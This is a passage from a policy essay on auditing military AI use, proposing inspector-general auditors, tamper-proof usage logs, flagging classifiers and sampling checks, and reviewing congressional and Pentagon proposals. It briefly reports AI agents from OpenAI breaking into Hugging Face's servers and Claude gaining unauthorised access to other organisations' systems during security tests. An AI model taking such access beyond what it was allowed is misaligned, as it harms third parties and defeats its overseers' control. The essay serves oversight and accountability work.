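METR's willingness to publish criticism is some evidence of its independence, and its reviews would be less useful without the access the company granted. But Gyges is right about where the power lies. For military AI, the bank supervisor is the better model. An inspector general could place auditors on the same floor as the analysts for a year at a time. They would learn the system as an embedded engineer does, but they would answer to the inspector general, and neither the developer nor the unit's commander could remove them.

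### OpenAI's dismissals

An outside evaluator needs someone inside the company to explain the records, and that person can get into trouble for it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

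OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no details of the violations.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three also feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would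 discourage others from disagreeing openly.

The public record does not settle who is right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule for honest safety reasons, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more eagerly when the disclosure is embarrassing. Whoever is right, the researchers and OpenAI disagreed about what one of the researchers could tell an evaluator the company had invited in, and the company made the final decision.

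An embedded engineer would face the same problem under a second set of secrecy rules, which carry criminal penalties. The law protecting whistleblowers at defence contractors might not help, because its list of approved recipients includes inspectors general and GAO but not private evaluators. If a private firm audits military AI, engineers should therefore send their reports to the inspector general, who can pass them to the firm. The developer's contract should also state in advance what its staff may tell the auditor, so that they don't have to guess and risk being disciplined.

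### A combined arrangement

The developer is best placed to record and flag requests, and an outside body with access to the legal files is best placed to judge them. The steps below would combine these roles, mostly using existing powers.

The system would log every request and tool call, with the order number and stated purpose. OpenAI could run the logging software. The inspector general could hold a copy of the log that neither OpenAI nor the unit could alter, and regularly compare it with the location file's own list of searches.

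A classifier would then flag the requests whose paperwork someone should read. One remedy Tillipman suggests for the loophole in the word "intentionally" is "process controls" that treat incidental results about Americans as regulated events. Under these controls, any answer that contained the movements of Americans would go to a reviewer, even if the analyst was looking for foreigners. The Laredo trace would need review because its results came mostly from phones in Texas.

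Cleared staff at the developer would sort the flags. They could dismiss obvious mistakes, such as a flag on a request about the Army's own delivery trucks, and would record a reason each time. Everything else would go to the inspector general with a short technical note. The engineer who built a tool should not sort flags from it.

Outside auditors would read the referred cases along with the orders, purchase contracts and approvals. They would also draw their own random samples from the dismissed flags and from the requests that nobody had flagged. Suppose a command's searches produce 400 flags in three months, and the developer's staff dismiss 360. If the auditors recheck one in five dismissals, as in Gujarat, they will read 72. If the staff had wrongly dismissed 18 flags, the auditors would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one. With only three wrong dismissals, the chance would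 be about 50%. A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that carelessness wasn't widespread, but it could easily miss an occasional cover-up.

An auditor's request for records can also lead an organisation to find gaps in its own checks. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while assembling material for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases of similar severity.

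For each case, the auditors would record a breach, no breach, a legal dispute or insufficient evidence. Their finding would go to a senior officer outside the unit, who would have two days to suspend the analyst's account or explain in writing why not. The auditors could not suspend the account themselves. The developer would not have to decide whether an order was lawful, and no operation would depend on how a company executive interpreted the Fourth Amendment.

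The inspector general would send the full findings to the defence and intelligence committees in Congress. If the Secretary forbade an audit, the committees could ask GAO to examine whatever it had access to. GAO should also review the arrangement every few years, because the inspector general's staff might grow too comfortable with the people they audit.

Finally, the inspector general would publish the number of searches, flags, referrals, breaches and undecided cases, and the number of cases in which someone had withheld a record. Following METR's practice, the inspector general should also state in the summary whether any conclusion depended on evidence that the public cannot see.

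The main weakness is that Hegseth could forbid the inspector general from auditing intelligence work such as the Laredo search. Congress could narrow that veto, for instance so that it doesn't cover searches of data about Americans.

### Proposals in Congress and at the Pentagon

When Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* described Congress as far from passing limits on military AI. Campaigners hoped to add such limits to the annual defence act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, wanted more openness about companies' dealings with the Pentagon and better testing before deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, wanted Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awarded a contract.

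Testing models before awarding a contract would catch some unreliable ones but could not show how anyone later used them. For example, someone could use a model to trace phones for a sheriff in June even though it had passed every test in March.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, reasoning that an operator with less time than that rubber-stamps the machine's choice. An auditor could easily check compliance by comparing two timestamps. But five seconds is a very low standard. Users of Israel's Lavender system could have spent ten seconds on each target and still complied. The rule also would not affect surveillance, since it covers only weapons.

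In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Responsibility is easier to enforce if the record shows who approved a strike and what they knew. The same committee's record-keeping rule for autonomous systems would therefore help an auditor more directly than Kelly's provision, but it would not cover the Laredo search, because the model used there was not selecting targets.

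In October the Center for American Progress urged Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to use the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. A U.S. House of Representatives text of the act, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. Section 234 would create a pilot programme for automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. Such tools typically show where sensitive data is and who can open it. They could help an auditor find a purchased location file, but they would not show why an analyst searched it.

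The most useful addition to the act for a checker would be a short provision that requires a usage record for every model on a classified network, gives the inspector general and GAO read-only access to the records, and sets a minimum period for keeping them. The provision would not change the dispute over autonomous weapons. It would bind every supplier equally, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching developers.

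On 2 March OpenAI said that the Pentagon would convene a working group of leaders from frontier AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be an important forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Such a group could usefully design a usage log, but it would be poorly placed to judge what the log contained. Its members control most of the systems that would have to produce the log, so they could agree on a common format, on who keeps which part, and on a definition of "tracking". But everyone on OpenAI's list of members sells the models, hosts them or uses them. The announcement does not mention inspectors general, congressional staff or civil liberties groups, and it gives the group no power to investigate.

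### Objections and replies

Each new reader of the log adds some risk of a leak. The combined arrangement adds relatively few readers, since the inspector general's staff can already see most of the files and the developer's engineers already work on the network. A stripped-down second copy of the log would limit the damage if a spy obtained it. Published totals could also hint at an upcoming operation if one command's searches suddenly tripled. Publishing only a single yearly figure for the whole department would avoid most of that risk.

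Most of the review would take place after the search, so the analyst would not have to wait for it. Entering an order number and a reason would take perhaps half a minute. That is trivial for a planned investigation but possibly too long when a unit is under fire, so the system should let users in an emergency give the reason afterwards. The log would mark these exceptions, and auditors would check whether any units claimed emergencies suspiciously often.

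In Gujarat, honest audits cost almost twice as much as unreliable ones. Twenty cleared reviewers at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $6 million a year, which is small compared with a contract worth up to $200 million. Finding the people is probably harder than finding the money. The Pentagon has struggled to fill its Responsible AI posts, and anyone with a Top Secret clearance who understands frontier models can earn a great deal elsewhere.

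Audits could interfere with command. Officers may hesitate to use a good tool if they expect an auditor to second-guess them, as some officials feared had happened at the FBI. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the searches that analysts decide not to make. The arrangement limits the interference by leaving every operational decision with an officer. An inspector general already examines how the military spends money and treats prisoners, and an audit of AI searches would be no more intrusive.

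If users know that the engineer who repairs their software also reports to the inspector general, they may stop mentioning problems over lunch, and units with something to hide may stop asking for help. Having separate staff sort the flags would reduce this suspicion but not remove it, because every engineer would still have to report an obvious crime. Some loss of candour is probably worth accepting, since what engineers learn in friendly conversation does little good if they cannot tell anyone.

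### Judging a claim that use is "verified"

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies' safety before anyone has agreed how to measure it. Cotra is writing about the danger that humans lose control of AI, where the science is young. Matching a search to an order is much easier. Still, Cotra's complaint that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute applies just as well to red lines. Before accepting that someone has verified the lawful use of a military model, a reader should ask:

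- What precisely did they verify, for which units and over what period?
- Who wrote the log, and did anyone compare it with a second record?
- Who chose the cases, and did they include requests that no classifier had flagged?
- Did the checker read the orders, purchase contracts and legal approvals, or only the conversations with the model?
- Who appointed and paid the checker, and who could end the checker's access?
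- Did a second team recheck a random sample of the results?
- Who could edit the findings, and does the published version say how much evidence is missing?
- When the checker found a breach, who had to respond, and by what date?
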